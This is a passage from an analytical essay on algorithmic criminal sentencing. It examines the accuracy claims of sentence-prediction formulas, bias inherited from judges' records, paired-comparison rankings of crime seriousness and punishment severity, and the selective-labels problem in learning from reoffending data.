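The *p* terms are percentage adjustments a court makes first, such as for being under 18, using excessive force in self-defence or playing a lesser part. The *q* terms cover more than twenty other matters, including confession, compensation and earlier convictions. A neural network, a flexible program with many adjustable weights, supplies *e*, the effect of facts the law doesn't list. The formula then keeps the result within the legal limits, which are six months to three years for minor injuries and three to ten years for serious ones.

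In an example with invented weights, a man who seriously injured someone starts at 36 months, and a second victim with a minor injury adds 8, making 44. He played a lesser part, so the formula takes off 10%, leaving 39.6. He is a repeat offender (+20%) but has paid compensation (−10%), so the last bracket adds 10%. If *e* is zero, he gets about 44 months.

Dai and colleagues tested the formula on a fifth of the judgments, and tested its two components separately.

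| | Minor injuries | Serious injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Legal formula without the network | 80.69% | 90.59% |
| Neural network without the legal formula | 85.66% | 94.38% |
| Both together | 86.66% | 95.25% |

The legal formula alone did worst. Its fixed percentages apparently leave out something that judges respond to, as a particularist would expect, although the network may simply have had more facts. The combination's one-point advantage over the network means little, because the researchers ran the versions that began from random weights ten times and kept the best run.

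The 95.25% score is 100% minus the average percentage error, not the share of sentences the program got right. To allow for the discretion that judges already have, Dai and colleagues counted an error as zero if it was within two months or 20% of the real sentence, whichever was larger. Any prediction from just over 11 months to just under 17 therefore counted as perfect for a 14-month sentence, as did any from 68 to 100 months for a seven-year sentence.

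By this measure, a program that gave 42 months to everyone who caused a serious injury would get a perfect score on every real sentence between 36 and 52 months. Dai and colleagues compared their formula with other learning programs but not with a constant guess, which might score well if many sentences lie near the three-year minimum. They also don't give the average error in months. One of their inputs is called "probation". If this refers to the court's decision to suspend the sentence, the inputs contained part of the answer.

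Jin, Zheng and Guo (2025), in *Adaptive Sentencing Prediction with Guaranteed Accuracy and Legal Interpretability*, give a better idea of the errors in months. They applied a similar formula to 4,305 judgments, using up to 82 facts about each case. It beat the standard learning methods they tried by about four percentage points for serious injuries and one for minor ones. They then estimated how accurate such a formula could be if all its weights were exactly right.

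Even then, actual sentences would vary around the formula's figure. Before trimming to the legal limits, the standard deviation was about 3.4 months for minor injuries and 9.2 months for serious ones. If the formula gave 12 months for a minor injury, about one defendant in three would have received less than eight and a half months or more than fifteen and a half. Jin and colleagues put the best achievable accuracy at 83.61% for minor injuries and 95.13% for serious ones. The higher scores that Dai and colleagues report don't contradict this limit, because Jin and colleagues used a stricter measure that makes no allowance for errors.

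More cases of the same kind would not remove this scatter. We would need to know where it comes from to tell whether it matters that a program ignores it.

### What the record leaves out

Some of the scatter comes from judges who disagree about the same facts, as the Polish candidates did, and some comes from facts that the judge knew but the dataset lacks. If a judge gives Cole 11 months when the formula gives 14, she may be more lenient than her colleagues, or she may have watched him apologise to the householder and believed him. The data can't distinguish these explanations if it records remorse only as a box that a clerk ticks for everyone who says sorry.

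An imitating program ignores the three months in either case. This makes sentencing more consistent if the judge was merely soft, but it takes away a reduction Cole had earned if she saw something that mattered. Rodger and colleagues likewise distinguish desirable from undesirable inconsistency, which is one reason they oppose automating sentences even with a much more accurate program. They want judges to be able to show mercy and to deal with cases that have no precedent.

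Chiao accepts that whoever uses the program has to watch for what psychologists call broken-leg cases, in which a rare event upsets an otherwise reliable prediction. If Cole lost the use of his legs a week before sentencing, the program would have little basis for adjusting its figure, because hardly any burglar in the training data would have been in his position. A judge who received the figure as advice would notice his wheelchair. In an autonomous system, someone needs the job of noticing it and the power to change the sentence.

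Prosecutors affect the record too. In the Chinese data, the grade of injury determines whether a defendant faces 6 to 36 months or 36 to 120. The programs learn only within each grade, so they never learn whether the grade was right.

Plea bargaining also distorts the data. A defendant may plead guilty in return for a lesser charge, so the data will show the crime he admitted, which may not be the one he committed. Suppose some burglars who carried knives persuade the prosecutor to leave out the knife. Their judges may still read about it in the file and sentence them a little more severely. Because the data record these burglars as unarmed, the program will add a little to the sentence of every burglar who really was unarmed.

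In China, some defendants sign an agreement accepting the sentence the prosecutor recommends. Jin and colleagues record this agreement as one of their facts. When the court adopts the recommendation, the program is learning to imitate the prosecutor.

### What averaging can repair

If we want an algorithm because we distrust judges' decisions, why train it on those decisions? Plus Magazine reports this objection from Tiarks, a critic of algorithmic sentencing. The best reply is that an algorithm need not copy any one judge. We can think of each recorded sentence as a sum:

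recorded sentence = right sentence + error that judges share + quirk of this judge

Suppose each judge's quirks typically shift a sentence by about six months, up or down at random and independently of the other judges. The quirks would then shift the average sentence of 100 judges in the same case by only about 0.6 months, because the random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of judges. A learning algorithm does something like this averaging across similar cases. Chiao mentions a related proposal by Laqueur and Copus for parole hearings, which they call synthetic crowdsourcing.

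But the designers still have to choose what kind of average to use, and the choice can change the sentence. Dai and colleagues trained the final version of their formula to minimise percentage error. Suppose judges gave 10 months to half of a group of identical offenders and 20 months to the other half. Predicting 10 for everyone is wrong by 50% in half the cases, while predicting 20 is wrong by 100% in the other half. Any figure in between also gives a larger average error than 10. Training the formula this way would therefore favour the lenient judges, and someone who saw the choice of error measure as a technical detail might not realise that it affects how severely people are punished.

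Sentences are harder to average when judges choose different kinds, as they did in the Polish examination. A program could predict the most common choice, a suspended prison term, for every such defendant. It could instead convert all the sentences to a scale of severity and find the middle, but the record of past sentences doesn't contain such a scale.

Averaging does nothing about the errors that judges share. If all of them give burglars four months too many, so will their average.

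Thomsen therefore thinks a program cannot learn to sentence justly from past sentences. A program can learn to forecast rain because people can check whether it rained without relying on the program's inputs, but nobody can check in this way whether a 14-month sentence was just. Thomsen thinks most past sentences were probably too severe, so a program trained on them would at best reproduce the injustice slightly more efficiently and consistently.

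Thomsen's evidence for this depends partly on philosophy. Some philosophers deny that being responsible for a crime is enough to justify any punishment. Others justify punishment by deterrence, but he cites research that makes him doubt that deterrence justifies present levels of severity. Several desert theorists also think current sentences exceed what offenders deserve. A judge who rejects all these views will not accept that she overpunishes. But the comparison with rain still applies to her, because she can't show that past sentences were right by pointing out that judges passed them.

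If courts were too severe by the same proportion for every crime, a single multiplier could correct the program's sentences. A legislature that wanted to cut all prison terms by 30% could multiply the program's output by 0.7, which would reduce Cole's 14 months to just under 10. The ratios between sentences would stay the same, so past practice would supply the ordinal part of proportionality and the legislature the cardinal part. But courts may be far too hard on drug couriers and about right on burglars, and a single multiplier cannot fix that. Someone would have to use information from outside the record to decide which crimes courts have misjudged, and by how much.

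Thomsen would instead have people program a theory of just sentencing by hand. The American commission's Just Deserts committee attempted something like this and produced a draft that required calculating fourth roots. Thomsen also worries that politicians under pressure to be tough would choose a harsh theory, whereas human judges now soften harsh laws. A program that learned from judges would copy some of that softening, an advantage of imitation that his argument leaves out.

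One could also defend imitation by lowering the standard. Chiao wants people to compare algorithms with existing courts, not with an ideal that no court has reached. *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing*, a chapter written in reply to him, agrees that small improvements are worth having but points out that we can't recognise an improvement without knowing the ideal we are moving towards.

Ryberg argues in *Sentencing Disparity and Artificial Intelligence* that greater consistency may not be an improvement if disparity is unfair because it breaches proportionality as retributivists understand it. Suppose burglars like Cole deserve 10 months, and half of judges would give them 10 while the other half would give them 18. A program that averages these sentences would give them all 14. This removes the disparity, but no one gets the sentence he deserves. The total excess is the same as before,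 but it is now spread across all the burglars. Someone who cares more about equal treatment than about desert may still prefer this.

Autonomous use also leaves the program with no new judgments to learn from except its own, a problem that advisory use largely avoids. Jin and colleagues designed their program to update its weights after each new judgment partly because views about crime change. Without new human judgments, the program would still be applying the attitudes of judges from 2026 in 2046, or gradually amplifying its own errors if its designers retrained it on its output. A court could avoid this by sending a random share of cases to human judges, who would need to decide without seeing the program's figure.

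### Why deleting race is not enough

Unlike general severity, racial bias lengthens some people's sentences and not others'. Chiao cites research suggesting that judges have the same kinds of implicit racial bias as other people. He also cites a study by Yang, which found greater racial disparities in sentences imposed by federal judges appointed after *Booker* made the Guidelines advisory than in those imposed by judges appointed earlier. A program trained on such sentences could learn the disparity.

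Withholding race from the program may not remove the bias, because other facts can stand in for race, and a learning algorithm will use them if they help it predict the biased sentences. Still, Donohue notes that designers can, at least in theory, blind a program to factors that a court may not consider. No one can do that to a judge who is looking at the defendant.

Suppose, for example, that judges sentence 100 white and 100 Black burglars whose crimes and records are identical, giving the white burglars 14 months each and the Black burglars 18. The north of the city is home to 80 of the Black burglars and 20 of the white burglars, and the rest live in the south. The designers delete race from the data and keep the address. Northerners received 17.2 months on average and southerners 14.8, so the program gives burglars those terms according to where they live.

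Black burglars then get an average of 16.7 months and white burglars 15.3, so the gap has shrunk from 4 months to about 1.4. But some of the bias now also affects white burglars in the north, who get 17.2 months instead of 14. With more facts, such as school, job and family circumstances, a program could often predict race more accurately than from an address alone, and the gap would grow back towards 4 months.

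Deleting the address as well would close the gap in this example, because everyone would get 16 months. Bagaric and Wolf favour carefully excluding considerations that discriminate, whether directly or indirectly. But 16 months is still two months more than judges gave the white burglars, so the bias would remain as a general increase in severity. Designers also cannot delete every stand-in, because some, such as previous convictions, are facts that the law requires a court to consider.

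Keeping race in the data during training may work better. The algorithm can then correctly attribute the extra four months to race, and will estimate that address has no effect. When the program sentences someone, the designers set race to white for every defendant, and everyone gets 14 months. This repair works only if the data record race accurately and the bias simply adds months. If judges are less willing to believe that a Black defendant is sorry, the entry for remorse is already biased, and the program will treat it as fact.

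Rodger and colleagues suggest checking a program by giving it pairs of cases that differ in only one detail, such as the offender's ethnicity. Nobody can do this with a real judge and defendant, so a program is easier to examine in this way. But the check would not reveal a problem with the program that used addresses, because changing the stated ethnicity would leave the address the same. A better check would also change the facts that tend to go with ethnicity.

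Thomsen describes another way groups can end up with different sentences. If members of one group have more previous convictions on average, a rule that adds months for previous convictions will give them longer sentences on average, even if no judge was ever biased. He argues that the difference comes from the theory of punishment and not from the machine, since a judge who applied the same theory would produce it too. That is correct, but it doesn't make the difference acceptable. Thomsen suggests that a just theory might sometimes deliberately give members of a vulnerable minority shorter sentences.

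Canadian law partly takes this approach. In *R v Gladue* (1999), one of the cases Chiao cites, the Supreme Court told judges to consider the background and systemic disadvantages of Indigenous offenders when sentencing them. A program without information on whether an offender is Indigenous could not follow that instruction.

### Predicting when a court will be harsh

Researchers from the American Civil Liberties Union, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Pennsylvania used about 57,000 sentences that federal district courts passed in 2016 and 2017 to build a model to identify "especially long" ones, according to Government Technology's *Criminal Justice Algorithm Predicts Risk of Biased Sentencing*. The model accounts for the case details judges are supposed to consider, so it does not necessarily flag a long sentence for a grave crime.

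In Law360's *Algorithms Have Potential To Reduce Sentencing Disparities*, the team says it wanted to estimate the danger that the justice system poses to defendants. Courts had tools for estimating the danger that defendants pose, but nobody had used such tools for this purpose. The researchers say that their model predicts about as well as existing risk assessment tools, and that anyone who thinks it too inaccurate to use should raise the same objection to those tools.

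This is a fair challenge to a court that already relies on risk scores, though it does not show that either kind of prediction is accurate enough. The consequences of a mistake also differ. If the ACLU model wrongly flags a sentence, a judge or lawyer spends time reviewing it, but if a risk assessment tool wrongly labels Cole dangerous, he may spend longer in prison.

The ACLU model also requires a much weaker assumption than an autonomous program does. It assumes only that a judge should be able to explain why her sentence is so much longer than usual, not that the usual sentence is right. A fact missing from the data may justify the difference, and she can point to it. The model cannot detect severity that all courts share, because it only compares sentences with one another. But because it identifies unusually long sentences and not short ones, it does not pressure lenient judges to become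 harsher, as the Chinese alerts about unusual sentences might.

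## Learning from human rankings of crimes and punishments

A program trained only on past sentences cannot detect that judges are too hard on burglars, because it has no other standard to compare those sentences with. Its designers could instead ask people what punishments they think crimes deserve. If they ask how many months a particular offender should serve, they will probably get poor answers, since few people can judge the difference between 14 months and 20. But almost anyone can say whether it is worse to burgle an empty house or to rob someone in the street at knifepoint, and a program can learn from such comparisons.

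### Why comparing is easier than counting

Someone who names a prison term has to judge how bad the crime is and then convert that judgement into months. The facts of the crime don't determine how to convert it, so two people who rank every crime the same way could still disagree about the sentence for a burglary, with one saying six months and the other five years. People don't have to make this conversion if they are asked only which crime is worse.

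Researchers have also tried a compromise called magnitude estimation, in which people score sentences relative to a reference, such as one month in prison with a score of 100. *Tackling selection bias in sentencing data analysis* (Pina-Sánchez and Gosling, 2020) reports that some people in focus groups did not understand that "four times smaller than 100" means 25. In earlier studies, people's scores for the same sentence varied greatly.

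Pina-Sánchez and Gosling, in *Enhancing the Measurement of Sentence Severity through Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, cite research in which people estimated the risk of arrest for different crimes. Each person put the crimes in a stable order, but the percentages varied from person to person and meant little in themselves. The prison terms people name may well be similar, in that their order is meaningful but the numbers are arbitrary, so better arithmetic might not help much.

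### From choices to scores

In the method of paired comparison, people see two crimes at a time and pick the worse one. The Chicago psychologist Louis Thurstone showed how to turn these choices into a scale in *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* (1927). If 90% of people think crime A is worse than crime B, but only 55% think B is worse than C, his method places A and B much further apart than B and C. He assumed that how serious a crime seems varies a little from one occasion to the next, so two crimes will often swap places if they are similar in gravity but rarely if they are very different.

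A later version, the Bradley-Terry model, gives each crime *i* a score *s_i* and predicts people's choices from the difference between two scores:

P(i ranked above j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)))

This is the same curve that logistic regression uses to predict rearrest. If two crimes have equal scores, the formula predicts that people will split evenly between them. To recover the scores from people's choices, we take the natural logarithm of the odds.

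Suppose that 90 of 100 people rank burglary above theft, and 73 of 100 rank robbery above burglary. We can set the score for theft at 0, because only differences matter. The other scores follow:

- burglary: 0 + ln(90/10) = 2.20
- robbery: 2.20 + ln(73/27) = 3.19

The model can now predict the result of a comparison that nobody has made. It predicts that a person will rank robbery above theft with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−3.19)), or about 0.96. If the designers then ask 100 people and only 70 rank robbery higher, a single scale of seriousness doesn't fit these answers.

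With many crimes, no set of scores will match every answer exactly, so a learning algorithm searches for the set that comes closest. It can also calculate each score from the facts of a case, as the earlier formula did for sentences. Suppose it learns to add 0.5 for a tool, 0.1 for each £1,000 stolen, 0.6 for lasting distress and 1.2 if someone was at home. Cole's burglary scores 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.5. A burglar who entered an occupied house without a tool, stole nothing and caused no lasting distress scores 1.2. The model predicts that 57 of 100 people would think Cole's crime worse, even if nobody has compared the two. People could also compare what happens after a sentence, such as a burglar finding work or burgling again.

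The gap between two crimes' scores measures how widely people agree that one is worse, not how much worse it is. Nearly everyone would say that stealing £110 is worse than stealing £100. If 99 of 100 people said so, the formula would put the two thefts 4.6 points apart, further than theft is from robbery. If all 100 did, the gap would be infinite. The spacing is sensible only where people sometimes disagree, and do so because the crimes are close in seriousness.

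### What people and courts have ranked

Thurstone asked 266 students at the University of Chicago to underline the more serious offence in each of the 171 possible pairs of 19 offences, guessing if they had to. The resulting scale implied, for example, that 83% would rank seduction above forgery, and 82% did. Some predictions missed by eight or nine percentage points, but on the whole a single scale described the students' choices well.

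It described the opinions of 1927. The students ranked every sex offence on the list above every property offence. One of the sex offences was seduction, which usually meant persuading a woman into sex with a false promise of marriage, and which was then a crime in many American states. A program trained on the students' answers would punish a seducer more severely than it would punish Cole.

About seventy years later, Stone (2000), in *Thurstone's Crime Scale Re-Visited*, put the same pairs to 260 college students. The students judged seduction and bootlegging less serious than the earlier raters had. Stone finds the two scales remarkably similar, but their correlation was only 0.51, so the old scale accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the new one. Some of the difference may come from who the students were. Even so, a court that relied on rankings would need to collect new ones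 from time to time.

The name of an offence also leaves out most of what a judge would want to know. An early survey asked 158 judges to compare crimes by name, and 80 returned the questionnaire. Some of the others wrote back that they could not compare crimes without the facts of each case. A sentencing algorithm would need those facts too. The category "burglary" covers both Cole and someone who ties up a family at gunpoint, so people ranking crimes for the algorithm would have to compare descriptions of cases.

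Francis, Soothill and Dittrich (2001), in *A new approach for ranking crime seriousness*, compared offences using real cases. They looked for people sentenced for two offences at the same court appearance and noted which offence received the more severe sentence. The offender and the judge are the same for both offences, so a long criminal record or a harsh judge cannot explain the difference. They demonstrated the method on the criminal histories of 7,442 people convicted of sexual offences in England and Wales in 1973 and followed until the end of 1994.

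Learning from rankings removes much of the scatter that affects programs trained on sentence lengths. It would also be less sensitive to sentences being too harsh overall, because doubling both sentences in a comparison would leave their order unchanged. But if judges wrongly treat one crime as worse than another, the ranking will contain the same mistake.

*Developmental Approach for Measuring the Severity of Crimes* (Ramchand, MacDonald and colleagues, 2009) applies the Bradley-Terry model to the order in which people commit different kinds of crime. The resulting ranking may be useful for studying how criminal careers develop, but it is a doubtful guide to punishment, since a teenager may shoplift before he burgles simply because shops are easier to get into.

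### Fines, community orders and prison on one scale

A sentencing algorithm needs a ranking of crimes and a measure of how severe a fine is compared with a community order or a suspended sentence. The ranking of crimes would be enough if every punishment were a prison term, but only about 7% of sentences in England and Wales are immediate prison terms.

Pina-Sánchez, Gosling and colleagues (2019), in *Have The England and Wales Guidelines Affected Sentencing Severity*, built a scale of severity from the answers of 21 magistrates, the part-time judges who deal with most minor crime. They expected that if they asked which of two punishments was worse, magistrates would recite the courts' informal ranking, which puts a community order above a fine, so they asked how often one could be more punitive than the other. On average, the magistrates thought a community order would be more punitive than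 a fine 77% of the time. Using the scale, the researchers confirmed that sentences had become more severe, but found no conclusive evidence that guidelines were the cause.

A revised version of the scale gives almost the same score to two months in prison and a 12-month term suspended for two years. A program could use such equivalences to avoid prison without making a punishment milder. But magistrates may misjudge how much a suspended sentence hurts, and there were only 21 magistrates, recruited through personal contacts.

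For their later scale, Pina-Sánchez and Gosling held a four-hour workshop with six experts, including people from the courts, universities and the Sentencing Council. The experts considered 18 sentences, from an absolute discharge (a conviction with no punishment) to three months in prison. They discussed 30 pairs in which either sentence could be the more punitive one, and agreed on how often each would be. They thought, for instance, that a demanding community order would be more punitive than a month in prison 40% of the time.

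The usual form of Thurstone's method assumes that every punishment varies equally in severity, but the experts disagreed. A community order might involve a little unpaid work or a long list of restrictions, whereas a month in prison is much more uniform. The experts estimated that a month in prison varies only a quarter as much in severity as a medium community order. Pina-Sánchez and Gosling therefore calculated the scale twice from the same comparisons, once with equal variation and once with the experts' estimates.

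The choice matters a great deal for long sentences. The table gives the severity of each term as a multiple of the severity of one month in prison, with an absolute discharge set at zero.

| Prison term | Revised magistrates' scale | Experts, equal spreads | Experts, unequal spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2.5 | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| 5 years | 9.1 | 12.3 | 3.0 |
| 20 years | 31.0 | 46.6 | 8.9 |

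If an algorithm set the punishment for a crime at nine times the severity of a month in prison, the sentence would be about five years using the magistrates' scale and about twenty using the experts' unequal spreads. The choice of scale could therefore add about fifteen years to a person's sentence.

Long prison terms are hard to scale because paired comparison calculates the distance between two punishments from how much people disagree about which is worse, and everyone agrees that two years in prison is worse than one. All three scales extrapolate from the first three months, and the magistrates' scale also uses their view that each extra month adds less severity than the one before. Such a scale might reasonably help a court choose between a fine and a community order, but it gives very weak support for choosing between five years in prison and twenty.

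Researchers can also use court records to place different punishments on one scale. A statistical model can give a high severity score to sentences that courts use mainly for serious crimes, and a low score to those they use mainly for minor ones. When researchers applied such a model to 60,662 offences sentenced in England and Wales between 2008 and 2010, a conditional discharge came out as equivalent to about 47 days in prison, a community order of under a year to about 72 days, and a fine to minus one day.

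Negative imprisonment results from extending the scale below the shortest prison terms. A more serious problem is that the model estimates how much a punishment hurts from the crimes for which courts use it. If courts often gave mild community orders for serious crimes, the model would rate those orders as severe. Pina-Sánchez and Gosling point out that such methods can produce absurd results, as when an earlier scale rated a shorter period of tagging and community punishment as more severe than a longer one.

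### From an order to a number of months

A ranking of crimes does not yield a number of months, as the starting points for burglary showed, and adding a ranking of punishments would not change that. Here are two possible sets of prison terms:

| | Theft | Burglary | Robbery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild scale | 1 month | 6 months | 12 months |
| Severe scale | 12 months | 60 months | 120 months |

Both scales preserve the order in the earlier example, so the 100 people's answers give us no reason to prefer one over the other. Cardinal proportionality needs an anchor, a fixed link between some crime and some amount of punishment.

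One anchor would not be enough to set the other sentences. Suppose we fix theft (score 0) at 1 month and robbery (3.19) at 12, and want to place burglary (2.20) between them. If each point of score adds the same number of months, burglary gets 8.6 months. If each point multiplies the sentence by the same amount, burglary gets 5.5. The designers have to choose the curve as well as its endpoints, because the comparisons don't determine which curve is right.

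Existing practice is the easiest source of anchors. A program could take the order of crimes from the public and set the overall level so that the average prison term stays the same as now. The Cambridge Crime Harm Index, which researchers use to weigh different crimes, similarly scores each offence by the starting point that sentencing guidelines recommend for a first offender. Thomsen's complaint that past sentences were too severe still applies to the overall level, but borrowing only that level does less damage than copying each sentence. If courts are unusually hard on drug couriers, the public's ranking could correct that without changing the average.

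A legislature could choose the anchors instead. It might decide that the least serious burglary deserves a community order and the most serious deserves six years in prison, then use the ranking to place the cases in between. This gives the decision to people whom voters can remove. It also encourages them to compete to set the toughest anchors. Raising the top anchor could lengthen many sentences at once, including those for crimes nobody had discussed.

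Another proposal starts from the number of prison places. If courts sentence 1,000 thieves, 500 burglars and 100 robbers a year, the mild scale requires 5,200 months of imprisonment and the severe scale 54,000. A government willing to provide 10,400 months could double every term on the mild scale. This at least forces the government to consider how much prison capacity harsher sentences require. But it is a very odd account of what people deserve, because if the number of burglaries rose, each burglar's sentence would have to shrink even though his crime was no less serious.

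The designers could also ask people to compare crimes with punishments. They might describe Cole's burglary, attach a prison term chosen at random, and ask whether the term is too harsh or too lenient. The term at which the answers divide evenly would become the anchor. People would be judging what we want to know directly, but would still only have to make a simple choice. The method works only if their answers depend on the burglary and the sentence, and not on whatever else they are thinking about.

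### How the other options change the answer

Experiments give reason to doubt this. In *Sentencing, severity, and social norms* (2013), people judged whether prison terms were appropriate while considering other possible terms. The same term seemed about four times as strict when it was the second longest option as when it was the fifth longest. People seem to have judged a term largely by its rank among the options.

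So 14 months for Cole might look lenient if a survey offered terms of up to ten years, but harsh if it offered nothing above 18 months. The designers could move the anchor just by choosing the options. Showing each person only one term would stop them from comparing it with others on the page, but they would still compare it with sentences they remembered, perhaps from news reports about the most serious crimes.

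Judgements about crimes can be influenced in the same way. In another of these experiments, people believed on average that 84% of others illegally downloaded more software than they did. Their ratings of how serious their own downloading was depended on where they believed it ranked, not on how much they downloaded. If most people think they are milder offenders than their neighbours, they may underrate the seriousness of their own crimes.

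Thurstone saw that recent experience could affect paired comparisons. *Thurstone Case 5, Rasch, DTF and DIF* describes how he asked 240 children in Mendota, Illinois, to compare pairs of 13 kinds of delinquency and say which deserved more severe punishment. About a week later the children watched a film about a gambler and repeated the comparisons, and the scale changed. If a court collected its rankings just after a notorious burglary, temporary anger might affect its sentencing for years.

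Comparing two crimes is probably still safer than judging one sentence against a list, because it gives people less to anchor on. Designers can vary the order of the pairs, spread the questions over a year or more, and repeat some of them to see whether people give the same answers. They can test the effect of a list by giving different people different lists. These tests would not reveal the right anchor, but they could rule out a useless one, such as an anchor that quadrupled when the list changed.

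### Whose ranking should count

Judges know the cases best and can tell a frightening burglary from a merely expensive one. But their rankings will reflect the guidelines they apply every day, so asking only judges partly defeats the purpose if the rankings are meant to check the courts.

The public often knows little about sentencing. Pina-Sánchez and Gosling cite a Scottish poll in which 17% of people thought an early guilty plea should make a sentence more severe. In another poll, 56% thought the average prison term in England and Wales was shorter in 2021 than two decades earlier, although it had grown by about half. Pina-Sánchez and Gosling would rather ask experts, and suggest criminal lawyers especially, because they talk with many different clients about which sentences those clients most want to avoid.

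This argument is good for the severity of punishments, which depends largely on what they are like to undergo, but weaker for the gravity of crimes. Someone can be badly wrong about average prison terms and still judge soundly whether burglary is worse than fraud. That judgment is partly moral, and courts punish in the name of the whole public. The public could therefore rank crimes, while people with experience of punishment rank sentences. The polls are more worrying for anchors, since someone who wrongly believes that sentences have been falling may ask for longer ones to compensate.

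Legislatures have, in a sense, ranked crimes by giving each one a maximum penalty. This ranking has democratic authority, but a maximum has to cover the worst possible version of a crime, so it is a poor guide to a typical one. The New South Wales Judicial Commission's *Selected articles* summarises research that compared a ranking based on maximum penalties with one based on the sentences courts passed between 2000 and 2005 on people without a record. The ranking based on sentences was better at predicting who would go to prison, as one would expect, since it was derived from what courts do. The comparison shows that legislatures and courts rank crimes differently, but it doesn't show which ranking is right.

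### When rankings conflict

People within each of these groups will disagree too. Thurstone's method assumes that most opinions about a crime fall close to the average. He admitted that this assumption was weak when the answers came from many people. Suppose half the public thinks possessing cannabis is a serious crime and the other half thinks it should be legal. The model will give it a middling score, and the algorithm will impose a middling sentence that hardly anyone supports.

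A scale can rank two crimes in the opposite order from the one most people chose. When Thurstone's students compared homicide with rape, 56% thought homicide worse. But the scale put rape at the top, because each crime's position also depended on how it compared with the other 17. Thurstone thought this might be due to unreliable data, and a 56% majority among 266 people is not far from an even split. Still, adding or removing other crimes from the list could reverse the order of two crimes, even if nobody changed their mind about either.

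Majorities can also go round in a circle. Imagine three people who rank burglary, fraud and assault as follows, from worst to least bad:

- Ana: burglary, fraud, assault
- Ben: fraud, assault, burglary
- Carla: assault, burglary, fraud

Two of the three people think burglary is worse than fraud, two think fraud is worse than assault, and two think assault is worse than burglary. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority views form a cycle, so they don't give the group a ranking. The Bradley-Terry model would give all three crimes the same score, and a program using it would punish them equally, although none of the three thinks they are equally bad.

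Collecting more answers would not remove this kind of conflict. The designers could fit separate scores for different groups and see which crimes change rank. The program can use the order with some confidence where the groups mostly agree. Where they differ a lot, someone has to decide whose view prevails, or place the crimes in a single band and accept that many people will think some of them belong elsewhere. Designers who average the answers make that choice for everyone, whereas a legislature could make it openly and defend it.

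## Learning from what happened after past sentences

People can say whether a burglary is worse than a fraud, but nobody can tell from a description of Cole's crime whether 14 months in prison will make him less likely to burgle again. Police and courts already record who is arrested or convicted again, and a program might be able to search those records for the sentence after which people like Cole reoffended least. This target has an advantage over judges' sentences and public rankings because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of what burglars deserve. But simply comparing how often people reoffended after each sentence gives wrong answers.

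### Why a prediction is not enough

Cole's risk assessment estimated a 60% chance of rearrest. To choose between prison and a community order, a court would need two estimates, one of how likely he is to reoffend if he goes to prison and one of how likely he is to reoffend if he gets a community order. The difference between them is the causal effect of prison on Cole. People with the same risk can respond to a sentence very differently. Drug treatment might halve the risk for a burglar who steals to buy heroin but have no effect on a burglar with the same risk who steals because his brothers do.

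The records hold only one of the two figures for each person, because someone convicted of a burglary either goes to prison for it or doesn't. Comparing the people whom judges jailed with the people whom they didn't can therefore be misleading. Suppose judges have sentenced 1,000 offenders, half low-risk and half high-risk.

| | Jailed | Of these, reoffended | Not jailed | Of these, reoffended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
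| Low-risk | 100 | 20 (20%) | 400 | 80 (20%) |
| High-risk | 400 | 200 (50%) | 100 | 60 (60%) |
| Everyone | 500 | 220 (44%) | 500 | 140 (28%) |

Prison makes no difference to reoffending among low-risk offenders and somewhat reduces it among high-risk ones. Yet it looks harmful in the bottom row, where 44% of those jailed reoffended compared with 28% of those not jailed, because the judges sent most of the high-risk offenders to prison.

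If the records include each person's risk, a program can compare high-risk people with one another and get the right answer. But suppose only the judge could see the risk, from how a man talked about his dealer or who came to court with him, and nobody wrote it down. The 1,000 people then look identical in the data, and the program has only the figures 44% and 28%. A million cases would give the same two figures more precisely.

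A program that chose the sentence with the lowest recorded reoffending rate would release everybody and predict that 28% would reoffend. The actual figure would be 40% (100 low-risk people and 300 high-risk ones), higher than the 36% under the judges' sentences. Prison looks more harmful in the records when judges are better at identifying dangerous people.

### Outcomes that nobody saw

Computer scientists call this gap in the data selective labels, because past decisions select which outcomes ("labels") anyone can observe. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) traces the idea to Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues, who studied it in bail decisions in 2017. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail until trial, nobody finds out whether the defendant would have come to court or committed another crime if released.

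A program trained on the released defendants therefore learns only how people behave when a human has already made a favourable prediction about them, as *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains. Suppose judges release teenagers charged with robbery only if a parent comes to court and promises to supervise them. If the data don't mention parents, the program will rate teenagers charged with robbery as safe, including those whose parents didn't come.

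Sentencing data is missing more outcomes than bail data. A judge who releases a defendant on bail finds out what he does when free, which is what she was trying to predict. But whatever sentence Cole gets, nobody will see what would have happened under the other sentences he could have received.

Without further assumptions, researchers can only give a range. In the example, 140 of the 500 people who stayed out of prison reoffended. If judges had released the other 500 as well, anywhere from none to all of them might have reoffended, so the overall rate would have been between 14% and 64%. The true figure of 40% lies inside that range, but a court could hardly base a policy on a range so wide. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) shows how additional assumptions can narrow such ranges. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers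 with Selective Labels* (2026) also gives only ranges for cases where the judge knew something the algorithm doesn't. To get a single answer, it has to assume that the data include everything relevant to the judge's choice, and that every kind of defendant had some chance of release.

Some researchers fill in the missing outcomes by trusting the judges. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes a method that looks for cases in which different decision-makers consistently refuse release, and assumes that the result would have been bad. This is reasonable if judges agree because the danger is obvious. But they may also agree because they share a prejudice, and if no one is released, no outcome can show that they were wrong. The law can also make them agree. In New Hampshire, a person arrested for murder may be ineligible for release even if the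 judge thinks he is safe.

A better method is possible where cases are assigned to judges at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. Researchers know how all 90 behaved after release, so they can have a program pick the ten riskiest to detain, then compare the crimes committed by the remaining 80 with those committed by the strict judge's 80.

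In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) used methods of this kind to estimate that an algorithm could cut crime by defendants on bail by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. They also found that it could do this while reducing racial disparities.

These figures are the largest gains found in simulations. In the Wisconsin bail trial, automatically following a much simpler tool would have produced worse decisions than the judge made. Bail also suits an algorithm unusually well, because the decision depends largely on a prediction. Comparing lenient and strict judges can't help with defendants whom even the most lenient judge detains.

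### Strict judges, lenient judges and cut-offs

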